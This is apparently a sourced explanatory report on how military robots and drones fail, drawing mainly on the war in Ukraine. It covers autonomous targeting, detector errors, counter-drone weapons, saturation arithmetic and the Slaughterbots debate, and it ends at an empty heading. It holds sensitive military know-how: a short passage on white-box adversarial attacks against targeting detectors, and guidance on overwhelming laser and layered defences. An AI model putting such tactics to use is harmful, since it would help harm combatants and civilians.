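# Vulnerabilities of intelligent military robots: physical, computational and informational

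## The parts of a military robot and the three levels at which it can fail

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that senses, computes and acts for an armed force on land, in the air or at sea, with or without a remote operator. Much of the recent evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots (uncrewed vehicles on wheels, tracks or legs) to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that these vehicles had made more than 100,000 front-line trips by 20 August 2026, about one every three and a half minutes. Most of their work is transport. In one Ukrainian brigade, about 95 percent of tasks involve carrying supplies or casualties, and 2 percent are combat (Bidochko, 2026).

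A robot is intelligent to the extent that its own software interprets sensor data and acts on it without waiting for a person. Intelligent robots range from a quadcopter that holds its height by itself while a pilot does everything else, to a drone with no radio on board that finds a fuel tank and dives at it.

Nearly all military robots share the same parts. The body carries the motors and the load, and a battery or fuel tank supplies energy. Sensors such as cameras and satellite-navigation receivers collect data. Navigation software works out where the robot is and where it should go. An onboard computer runs this software along with any learned models, which are programs trained on examples rather than written rule by rule. A radio link connects the robot to an operator, who is also part of the system.

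*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes how data move through a robot in a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The sensing software turns raw readings into obstacle positions and maps. The planning software turns the map into waypoints, and the control software turns the waypoints into motor commands. An error at an early stage therefore passes to the later ones. If the navigation receiver gives a position that is two kilometres off, the planning software will correctly compute a route from the wrong place, and the motors will follow it.

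The weaknesses sort into three levels:

- **Physical:** the robot's body and its energy supply.
- **Computational:** sensor inputs, program code and learned models.
- **Informational:** the commands, reports and AI outputs that pass between robots, operators and commanders.

A single attack can cross all three levels. Neupane and colleagues describe a civilian case from 2015 in which hackers remotely broke into a moving Jeep Cherokee. The car's electronics did not check who had written the code they received, so the hackers could reprogram a chip that passes instructions to the steering and brakes. A forged message came in over the network (informational), changed a program (computational) and reached the brakes (physical). Fiat Chrysler afterwards recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

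### Who chooses the target

The damage a failure at one level can do depends on the robot's autonomy, meaning how much of the navigating, target-finding and acting it does without an operator. Three degrees of autonomy matter most for armed robots, and armed forces were using all three in 2026, though on very different scales.

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and fires its weapon. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an operation north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, where Ukrainian operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad without sending any infantry. Starlink satellite terminals have made such operations practical, but the robots work only as well as their connection. Ground robots have mostly remained under remote control because even those with the latest machine vision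 struggle to cross churned-up ground.

With automatic guidance in the last stretch, the operator picks a target on the video feed, the onboard software locks on to that patch of the image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, even if the radio link drops. Until the summer of 2026, this was the only job that either side gave to machine vision on a large scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* shows Ukrainian drones that find, follow and destroy a target, while soldiers insist that people still make the decision to attack. The soldiers have good reason to stress human control, and their account of routine practice is hard to check from outside.

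In independent target selection, the software makes the final choice. The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from such a system. Meduza reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Drones of this type that investigators examined had cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator. They contained small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars, which resellers sell in Russia although Nvidia does not (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Investigators believe that someone programmed the drone to fly to the station,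 and that its software would choose something to hit, such as a propane tank, near the end of the flight.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but the evidence for which target the software selected that day is weaker. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the station, so it may never have reached a tank. The account of its targeting relies on code that Ukrainian experts read in the wreckage. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, but the published account does not show the computer from the fatal strike.

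Some weapons can already find and attack targets on their own. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, does this with radar transmitters, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that the head of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front and attacked whatever they detected in a set area. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, but this account comes only from the manufacturer. In January 2026, on a snowy test range in Sweden, a drone running Scaleout Systems software spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it. A pilot was on standby but did not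 intervene.

In each of these recent cases, people still set the limits within which the drone operated. Someone chose the petrol station or the stretch of front, and Amir (2026) stresses in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the Swedish drone worked from a map people had drawn. There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, and arguments about whether a drone is "fully" autonomous are often about how wide those limits have to be. In practice, a remotely controlled robot is in trouble when its link fails. A robot that selects its own targets can work without the link, which is why armies want it, but then nobody is there to catch an error in its vision software.

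### How a detector learns, and how it errs

That vision software is usually a detector, a learned model that finds and labels objects in sensor data and gives each one a confidence score. To build one, engineers collect thousands of pictures, and people draw a box around every vehicle and label it. The model is a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is meaningless at first.

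Training corrects this in small steps. For each picture, a program compares the model's boxes and labels with the human ones and boils the difference down to a single number, the error *E*. It then works out, for every weight *w*, whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error, and moves it slightly that way:

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and *η* is a small step size. After many repetitions, the engineers freeze the weights and copy them to the drone. The weights encode whatever set the tanks apart in those particular pictures, since no one writes down that a tank has tracks and a turret. If every tank in the collection stood in mud, mud may be one of the features they encode.

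The confidence score is the model's output for how well an object fits a label. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed the designation of a military vehicle and a figure of 89 percent. This figure means "right 89 times in 100" only if engineers have checked a large batch of objects with that score and found 89 percent of the labels correct, and even then only for scenes like the ones they checked. A detector can also give a very high score to an object unlike any in its training data.

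Someone also has to set a threshold, the score above which the system treats an object as a target. The detector can produce false positives, such as labeling a tractor as a tank, and false negatives, such as missing a tank. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and no setting eliminates both.

When targets are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an area holds 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, and a detector flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and 2 percent of the civilian ones as targets. It will flag 18 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so more than half of the vehicles it flags are civilian.

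An enemy may try to cause such errors. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can apply the formula above to the picture instead of the weights to find which changes to the image would raise the error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no knowledge of the model and must work from guesses, from similar models or from watching how the robot behaves.

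A crash can narrow that gap. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted and its recognition code was still readable. Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images the drone used to hold its course and the kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Full white-box knowledge would also require the weights, but this information was already much better than guesswork. Some of the drones in the attack failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so a failure at the physical level exposed the computational level to inspection.

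### One mission, level by level

A fault is a failure that no enemy intended, such as a software bug or a wheel stuck in mud, while an attack is deliberate. Engineers can measure how often a fault occurs and plan for that rate, but an attacker looks for the conditions in which a robot performs worst and creates them.

The other distinction is between losing the robot and failing the mission. *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated* (Levytska, 2026) describes a robot that failed its mission because it never reached its destination near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, but that its unit later recovered. A few weeks earlier, another robot in the same sector took a direct hit from an FPV drone, a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies into its target using its onboard camera. The robot still brought out two wounded soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground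 drone takes direct FPV hit* (2026).

The Bizon mission, which Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade made public on 5 March 2026, falls somewhere between these. A soldier near Pokrovsk had stepped on a mine and lost his foot. The route to him was about 12 km each way, heavily mined and under fire, and his commander judged that people could reach him only on foot. The brigade sent a Bizon ground robot with a closed capsule for the casualty. *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated* (Levytska, 2026) quotes the crew on what happened after they loaded him.

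| Event | Level | Fault or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drones fill the sky, and the crew receives an order to stop and hide | Informational | Neither; the order was genuine |
| Nets along the road make it hard to turn into the forest, so the robot halts in the open | Physical | Neither; an obstacle |
| A Russian FPV drone hits the robot | Physical | Attack |
| Contact with the casualty goes silent for 10 to 15 minutes | Informational | Result of the attack |
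| The commander reports that the robot was probably hit and may be lost | Informational | An honest guess made without data |
| Netting gets tangled and slows movement in bad weather | Physical | Fault |

The soldier then phoned to say he had no new wounds. According to *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, he had jumped out of the capsule and reached a position of the neighbouring 68th Brigade by himself. ArmyInform also reports that the robot was moving when the drone struck, while the crew remember it standing still. In both accounts, other soldiers finished the evacuation. The whole rescue took about 12 hours, and doctors later amputated what remained of the foot.

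The robot did not complete its journey, but the mission succeeded because the casualty could move and friendly troops were close by. Neither account mentions a failure at the computational level, which is to be expected because people were driving the robot and its software had few decisions to make. The most frightening part of the day for the commander was a gap in information. For a quarter of an hour or more, he could not tell whether a man had died or an intercom had broken.

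### Why small risks add up

A mission like this needs many things to go right in a row. Imagine one with six stages: the battery lasts, the body survives the route, the position is correct, the vision software reads the scene properly, the link holds, and the commander gets a true report. Give each stage a nine in ten chance of success (an invented figure, chosen for easy arithmetic). The chance that all six succeed is

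0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or about 53 percent, little better than a coin toss. For the whole mission to succeed nine times in ten, every stage would have to work more than 98 percent of the time.

The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in another. Real stages are often linked, as when the drone that hit the Bizon both damaged the machine and silenced the intercom. If all six stages always failed together, the mission would succeed 90 percent of the time. If no two ever failed on the same mission, the six 10 percent risks would add up to 60 percent, and the mission would succeed 40 percent of the time. The 53 percent figure lies between these limits, and only records from real missions could show where a given robot falls.

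The same arithmetic favours the attacker. Reducing just one of the six stages from 90 percent to 30 cuts the overall figure from 53 percent to about 18, whereas making one stage perfect raises it only to 59.

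## Destroying the machine, from 1942 to 2026

In 1942 the German army began using a small tracked robot called the Goliath. It was 1.5 metres long and weighed 370 kg. It carried 60 kg of explosives to a tank, building or bridge and was destroyed when they detonated. Its top speed was 6 km/h. Its armour was 5 mm thick, and its belly cleared the ground by only 11.4 cm, so a small pile of rubble could stop it. The operator steered it through a trailing cable.

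The Goliath's worst fault was its cable. *Back to the drawing board*, a military-history article, recounts that Polish fighters in the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 had few anti-tank weapons, so they sent volunteers forward to cut the cables before the Goliaths arrived. On the beaches of Normandy, artillery blasts severed the cables. Germany still built 7,564 Goliaths. Britain tried a similar wire-guided device, but its motors overheated and it could not cross ordinary battlefield ground. The General Staff rejected it in 1944.

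Radio and satellite links have since replaced the cable on ground robots, so an enemy can now break the link without crawling up to the robot with wire cutters. Rough ground still stops these robots, and rifle fire can still destroy them.

Control cables have returned, now on flying drones. Both sides in Ukraine fly attack drones that trail a thin optical fibre, because nobody can jam a signal inside it. The fibre can snag on trees or break. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a Ukrainian prototype in which an electric motor spins a long stretch of razor wire to cut any fibres that settle across it. The prototype uses the Warsaw volunteers' idea of cutting the cable, though the newsletter expresses doubt that the device is practical.

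### Losses on the ground in Ukraine

Bidochko says that mines, FPV drones, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain frequently destroy Ukrainian ground robots, but doesn't give each one's share. Artillery belongs on the list too, since *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian forces use both artillery and FPV drones against robots carrying wounded soldiers.

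These causes often work together. A mine that breaks a track may leave the motors, battery and radio intact, but the robot can no longer move, and a drone pilot can then take time to hit it. Mud can also immobilize a robot, though more slowly. A robot tends to reuse the same few passable routes, so the enemy can learn where to lay mines.

Two monthly counts from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's combat information system, help show the scale. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports how many supply and evacuation missions Ukrainian robots carried out. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports how many Russian ground robots Ukrainian drones destroyed or knocked out.

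| Month in 2026 | Missions by Ukrainian ground robots | Russian ground robots struck by drones |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 25,143 | 511 |

By early September the Ukrainian total for the year had reached about 112,000 missions, and the monthly figure had more than tripled since January. Dividing one column by the other does not give a loss rate, because the missions are Ukrainian and the losses are Russian. The loss column also leaves out robots lost to mines, guns and mud.

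Even the count of Russian losses is uncertain. By late November, the Ukrainian figure for Russian ground robots hit in 2026 had passed 4,000. The General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The first count is higher despite covering less than one year, while the second covers nearly five, so they cannot be measuring the same thing. One likely reason is that some hits do not destroy the robot. Crews recover damaged robots, and two pilots may each report a strike on the same machine.

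### How many trips a robot survives

Near Kupiansk, in north-eastern Ukraine, a ground robot now survives only three or four missions, down from 12 to 15 earlier, according to a commander in Khartiia, a Ukrainian unit that began using such robots early (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). The commander blames FPV drones and mines.

If a robot faces the same risk on every trip, the average number of trips it makes, counting the one on which it is lost, is one divided by that risk:

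average trips = 1 / chance of loss per trip

Robots that last an average of 12 to 15 trips are therefore lost on about 7 or 8 percent of trips. If the average is three or four, the loss rate is 25 to 33 percent, so at least one new robot in four does not return from its first trip.

This is one officer's estimate for one hard stretch of the front, and it cannot hold everywhere. If all the robots behind August's 25,143 missions had lasted only three or four trips, Ukraine would have lost between 6,300 and 8,400 that month. Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, reports that Ukraine may receive 50,000 robots in 2026, or about 4,200 a month. If each robot lasted 12 to 15 trips, Ukraine would lose about 1,700 to 2,100 a month, which that supply could easily cover. The true average is therefore probably well above the Kupiansk figure, but if the rest of the front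 became like Kupiansk, Ukraine would lose robots faster than it received them.

Armies accept these losses because the alternative is to send people. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His side sent six ground robots to fetch him and lost all six. The seventh brought him back alive on a 64-kilometre mission. Bidochko concedes that this looks disastrous by the usual measures of attrition, but argues that it was better than repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground. Murdoch describes an evacuation that took four robots.

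Sending several robots can make up for the unreliability of each one. Suppose each robot has only a 30 percent chance of completing a rescue (an invented figure). The chance that all seven of seven robots fail is 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent. This works only if the soldier can wait and the robots that fail do so before reaching the soldier, because a drone that destroys a robot on the way back may also kill its passenger.

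Sending robots in large numbers has not been enough for a successful attack so far. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine attacked with 28 armed robots and no soldiers in autumn 2026, and that Russian drones defeated them. Axe plays down the defeat because Ukrainian factories build enough ground robots for the army to try again and perhaps succeed. It might, but a larger attack also gives the defender's drone pilots more targets, and an assault cannot turn back or wait for bad flying weather as supply robots can.

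### Drone boats

Mud doesn't hinder a drone boat, but the boat has no cover on open water. Aircraft can see its wake from far off and attack from above, and a boat packed with explosives has no defense against them.

Ukraine responded by arming some boats with anti-aircraft missiles. The Magura V7, a remotely steered 23-foot speedboat, can wait at sea for days to ambush aircraft. In May 2025 it shot down two Russian Su-30 warplanes, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Ukraine has also begun putting interceptor drones, which are built to destroy other drones in flight, on modified Maguras to stop Russian drones coming in over the Black Sea.

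Boats now also carry land robots. In July 2026 one of them took a ground robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit and released it on the shore, where it engaged targets. Bidochko reports that the fighters who carried out the mission believe it was the first of its kind. Sinking the boat on the way would have destroyed both machines. Public figures for boat losses are scarce, so there is no estimate for boats comparable to the one the Khartiia commander gave for ground robots.

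### Guns, rockets and nets

Flying robots are harder to hit, and the defender has to find them first. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study of American drone defences, explains that existing air-defence radars are designed to detect fast jets at high altitude, while small drones fly low and slowly. The defender must detect the drone, locate it, confirm that it is hostile, choose a weapon, fire and check the result, usually within minutes.

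According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), even a radar on a tower or hilltop can detect a small drone only a few kilometres away, and radar is almost useless against FPV drones. Soldiers at the front often rely on their eyes and ears. Many also carry receivers that pick up a drone's radio signal, but these can't detect a drone that doesn't transmit.

Guns are the oldest way to destroy a drone. They are plentiful and their ammunition is cheap, but a bullet averaging 500 metres per second takes a second to reach a drone 500 metres away. A drone flying at 50 metres per second moves 50 metres in that time. The gunner therefore has to aim at where the drone will be, and a small drone can swerve before the bullet arrives.

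There are two ways round this. One is to fire many rounds. The American C-RAM gun, which defended US bases in the Middle East against Iranian drones, fires hundreds of rounds in a few seconds, at a few dollars each. The other is to use a shell with a proximity fuse, a small sensor that sets off the charge when the target is near, so that fragments can destroy it without a direct hit. Both kinds of gun have a short range, so a country needs a great many of them, with crews. Meduza judged in July 2026 that nobody had yet solved either the aiming problem or the problem of many drones arriving together.

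Rockets and missiles have a longer range but cost more. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a guided rocket costs under $20,000 and a short-range anti-aircraft missile $450,000 to $1 million. Heat-seeking missiles are also less effective against electric drones, which give off little heat.

The price of interceptors matters because their targets are so cheap. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* describes a British F-35B pilot who fired two air-to-air missiles at a pair of Iranian Shahed-type drones over Jordan. The missiles probably cost at least ten times as much as the drones did to make. In the opening days of the 2026 Iran war, the United Arab Emirates tracked 689 drones and intercepted 645 of them, about 94 percent. The other 44 got past, and the defence used up interceptors faster than current buying plans can replace them.

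BAE Systems tested a cheaper weapon for its Typhoon fighter and called the result "a game-changing capability". The company paid for the trial itself, so its verdict is weaker evidence than the Emirati figures, which come from combat.

Defence against drones depends on experience as well as equipment. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during Russian raids that peaked at 800 strike drones, about 20 drones crossed into Poland. NATO forces shot down four, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*. *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, is based on interviews with Americans who helped defend Israel against a mass attack. It calls that defence an unprecedented success but warns that most US allies lack the tools it relied on.

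Nets need no aiming. Ukrainian and Russian troops hang them over roads and build cages around vehicles, so that an attack drone gets caught or explodes too early. These barriers do little against bombs that a drone drops from above or charges with a timed fuse, and a net protects only what stays under it.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone is a small aircraft used in place of an expensive missile. Some ram the target, some explode beside it and some fire a net into its propellers. Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs about $2,500. An operator or a radar on the ground guides the interceptor close to the target, and onboard machine vision can take over for the final approach. Some Ukrainian models reportedly carry a parachute so they can land after a miss and fly again.

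Russia's camera-guided Yolka interceptor reportedly works less well when its crew launches it towards the sun. It also has no warhead, so it may only damage a large drone, which over a city could then fall on a house.

Speed is the bigger problem. An interceptor chasing from behind closes the gap only at the difference between the two speeds:

time to catch = starting gap / (interceptor's speed − target's speed)

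An interceptor that flies at 80 metres per second and starts 1.5 km behind a drone flying at 50 metres per second gains 30 metres every second. It catches the drone after 50 seconds, having flown 4 km. If the drone flies at 100 metres per second, the interceptor falls further behind, so the crew must launch from ahead of the drone and intercept it head-on. The two machines then close at 180 metres per second, and an interceptor that misses is too slow to turn and catch up.

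Russia seems to have done this calculation. Meduza suggests judging interceptors by how the Russian army has responded, since both the manufacturers and Ukraine's military have reasons to praise them. Interceptors defend Kyiv well, and in the months before July 2026 Russia attacked the city with jet-powered versions of its usual long-range drone. These fly at least twice as fast, and the jet engine costs roughly ten times as much as the piston engine it replaces. Russia has also fitted rear-facing cameras to some drones so they can dodge pursuers.

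This is good evidence that the interceptors work, because an attacker would be unlikely to pay ten times as much for an engine to escape them if they didn't. It also suggests that their success may not last.

### Lasers and microwaves

A laser weapon destroys a drone by heating it. The beam has to stay on one spot until the casing burns through or something behind it fails, and this period is called the dwell time. For a given target, it depends on how much power actually arrives:

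dwell time ≈ energy needed to do the damage / power absorbed at the spot

Fog, rain, dust and humid air scatter or absorb part of the beam. If half of the power is lost on the way, the dwell time doubles. Smoke screens have the same effect. A twisting drone also lengthens the dwell time, because the beam slides off the heated spot and has to start again on a cold one.

Each laser shot costs little more than the electricity it uses, and a laser has no ammunition to run out of. But it can engage only one target at a time, and its large power supply and cooling system make it hard to move. A weaker beam aimed at a drone's camera can blind the drone without destroying it, though the beam must still stay on the lens. By July 2026 armies had tried some lasers against drones in combat, but large-scale use was still a long way off.

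High-power microwave weapons attack a drone's electronics with a strong pulse of radio energy. Wires and metal tracks on the circuit boards act as small aerials, and the pulse drives a current through them. Drone electronics run on small voltages, so a large enough surge can scramble the flight computer or burn out a chip. Because the pulse spreads over an area, it can hit every drone there at once, and it can work on drones that have no radio.

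That same spreading limits the range. Beyond a short distance from the weapon, the power per square centimetre drops with the square of the distance, so a drone twice as far away receives a quarter as much. Pettyjohn and Campbell give a range of only a few kilometres and call these weapons a last line of defence. If the pulse fails, the drones are already too close to leave time for another defence.

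The obvious protection is a closed metal skin, which carries the current around the outside and keeps most of it away from the circuits. But drones need openings for cameras, motors and cables, and energy leaks in through those openings, so good shielding adds weight and cost. A defender who uses a pulse against drones also has to protect friendly electronics from it, including nearby civilian ones.

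In a test, the American Leonidas microwave system brought down 49 drones at once. This shows that one pulse can disable many drones, which no laser can do. But Meduza, which reports the figure, notes that nobody had used such a weapon in combat by July 2026. Pettyjohn and Campbell complain that American trials often use unrealistic copies of enemy drones and crude tests of electromagnetic weapons, which gives a false sense of confidence. A result against unshielded drones in a neat group would be weak evidence of how a weapon would perform against shielded ones arriving from several sides. Even so, Pettyjohn and Campbell consider microwave weapons the most capable technology against swarms and want the Pentagon to buy them in quantity.

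### Twenty drones and one laser

Guns, interceptors and lasers can all be saturated, meaning that more targets arrive than the defence can handle in the time available. If 20 drones flying at 50 metres per second are first detected 3 km from a base, they arrive in 3,000 / 50 = 60 seconds. A laser that needs 5 seconds per drone can stop at most 60 / 5 = 12, so the other eight reach the base.

In general, with detection distance *d*, drone speed *v* and time per target *t*, the limit is

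*N* = *d* / (*v* × *t*)

The result of 12 depends on three assumptions that favour the laser: the beam works at full strength from the first moment, moving it from one drone to the next takes no extra time, and nobody needs a few seconds to check whether the drones are hostile. If that check takes 10 seconds, the limit falls to 10 drones. The limit falls to six if dust doubles the dwell time, or if the drones are jet-powered and fly at 100 metres per second.

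Better detection helps as much as a better weapon. If the base sees the drones at 5 km, it has 100 seconds, which is just enough to stop all 20. A second laser would also be enough, since two can stop 24, but the attacker can offset each extra laser by adding 12 drones. If the 20 drones arrived one every 5 seconds, a single laser could in principle stop them all, so a competent attacker makes them arrive together.

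Building defences in layers gives each layer a chance to stop drones that the previous one missed. If interceptors, guns and a microwave weapon each stop 70 percent of the drones that reach them, then in an attack by 20 drones, six get past the first layer, about two past the second and, on average, about 0.5 past the third. This assumes that each layer still stops 70 percent when the attack is large, which is false if, for example, the guns use all their ammunition on the first wave and have none left for the second.

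### The dispute over small killer drones

Researchers argued about this before the large drone wars began. In November 2017, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. A character says there is no defence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, appears at the end to ask for support.

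Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, replied that December. He wrote in the opening of his article, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (Center for a New American Security, 2017), that the film works as propaganda but fails as an argument. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his main points. He agreed that the technology was feasible but said the film needed four further assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the drones in the film.

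Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues answered in January 2018, in an article that the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces at length. Their central argument was that a small number of people can launch as many autonomous weapons as they can buy, because the weapons need no individual supervision. In large quantities, each might cost less than an assault rifle.

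They doubted that anyone could quickly develop a defence that was cheap, effective and able to cover a wide area. They pointed to the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to find a countermeasure, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its defences were at most 1.5 percent effective, down from nine months earlier.

The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Russell had told a reporter that he expected countermeasures, perhaps an electromagnetic weapon or a cloud of counter-drones, but doubted whether anything would work against millions of drones, according to Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*. In a final reply that CNAS (2018) dates to 2 February, Scharre attributed the remaining disagreement as much to politics and human institutions as to engineering. Scharre (2018) noted in *Debating Slaughterbots and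 the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that armed groups had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and a Saudi-flagged oil tanker with three remote-controlled boats. He expected larger and more autonomous attacks of this kind, but doubted that such groups would reach the scale of mass destruction.

The war has since produced evidence on both sides. The Blitz comparison now looks weak for large, long-range drones, since the interception rate over the Emirates was 94 percent, far above the 1.5 percent in the comparison. But those drones are much bigger than the ones in the film, and they fly over countries that can afford missiles.

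The FPV drone is the closest real weapon to the one in the film, and on this point Russell and Tegmark's side was closer to right. Chicken wire, in the form of nets and cages, does stop many FPV drones, but it doesn't restore an army's freedom of movement. Advancing a hundred metres in Ukraine can take days or weeks of preparation, because drones spot and strike anyone caught in the open. In Lebanon, Israel's vehicle-protection systems were among the world's best but were ineffective against Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones, so its troops had to spread out their vehicles and hang up nets. Russell and colleagues doubted that a cheap, wide-area defence would come quickly, and more than eight years after the exchange there still isn't one.

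Scharre's doubts about mass destruction have held so far. Governments mass-produce small armed drones, and Ukraine alone aimed to make 4.5 million drones of all kinds in 2025. But nearly all of them still need a pilot, and trained pilots are scarce, so Russell and colleagues' argument about scale, which assumes weapons that need no pilots, does not yet apply to them. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers on catastrophic risk, reached a similar view for different reasons. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths and judged that armed swarms were unlikely to cause one in the near term, because production limits and costs left them unable to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction.

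Production looks like less of a limit now that factories make drones by the million. The need for pilots still limits the scale, but the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently flew without them. If such drones become common, the war will start to test the argument that Russell and colleagues actually made.

### Cheap robots or tough ones

If a robot is likely to be lost anyway, an army can buy many cheap ones or try to build one that survives. The simplest comparison is the cost of losses per trip:

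cost of losses per trip = price × chance of loss

If a hypothetical $20,000 robot is lost on a quarter of its trips, roughly the rate near Kupiansk, losses cost an average of $5,000 per trip. A tougher robot at $80,000 would have to be lost on only about 6 percent of its trips to match that cost.

Armour alone is unlikely to do that. It stops small charges and fragments, but it makes the vehicle heavier and slower, and drones with anti-tank warheads can still destroy tanks that Russian crews have covered in extra sheet metal. A robot's tracks and sensors also stay exposed, however thick its armour is.

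The air war in Ukraine also supports the case for cheap machines. Before 2022, both Ukraine and Russia planned to rely heavily on reusable drones, but Ukraine lost nearly all of its Turkish-made Bayraktars within months of the full-scale invasion. Cheap one-way drones, which are expendable and saturate defences, then took over.

Cheap robots have drawbacks, though. When a robot is lost, so is its cargo, and soldiers go without the ammunition or water they were waiting for. Griessel points out that Ukraine's many manufacturers build to no common standard, which makes large numbers of robots hard to operate. A unit with five models needs five sets of spare parts and drivers who know all five. Cheap machines also tend to become more expensive, because designers respond to each new defence by adding better navigation, a faster engine or machine vision. Meduza argues that this is slowly reducing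 drones' main advantage.

A third choice may be to make robots hard to catch. The Khartiia commander compared today's ground robots to Persian elephants and said that the army needs Arabian steeds, which suggests quicker and more agile machines. Speed, which the Goliath most obviously lacked, shortens the time a robot spends where drones can find it.

*Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) reports that many US models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. An army that has not yet lost thousands of robots has less reason to design for such losses, and one that expects to fight overseas may prefer to ship fewer, more capable machines.

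Whether cheap robots are the better choice probably depends on the cargo. They suit ammunition, because another can follow if the first is lost. A wounded soldier, however, needs the robot carrying them to survive the trip. A Ukrainian company that builds both robots and armoured vehicles says that the robots complement the vehicles and cannot replace them (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). The company has an interest in selling both, but its point seems right for evacuation. Ukraine is 80 percent short of the armoured vehicles it needs for medical evacuation, and the 3rd Assault Brigade already moves all of its wounded off the battlefield by robot.

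## Running out of power

An army can lose a robot to an empty battery, without any enemy action. The motors, computer and radio all stop at once, so the robot fails physically, computationally and informationally.

People cope with an energy shortage much better than robots do. A soldier who eats 3,500 kilocalories a day uses about 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and one kilogram of body fat stores roughly 9 kWh. A day without food therefore leaves a soldier slower and weaker but still able to walk, shoot and report. When a truck runs out of fuel, its crew can fetch more or leave on foot. A stranded robot needs someone to come to it, although the army bought it to avoid sending people on such trips.

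### Petrol, batteries and mud

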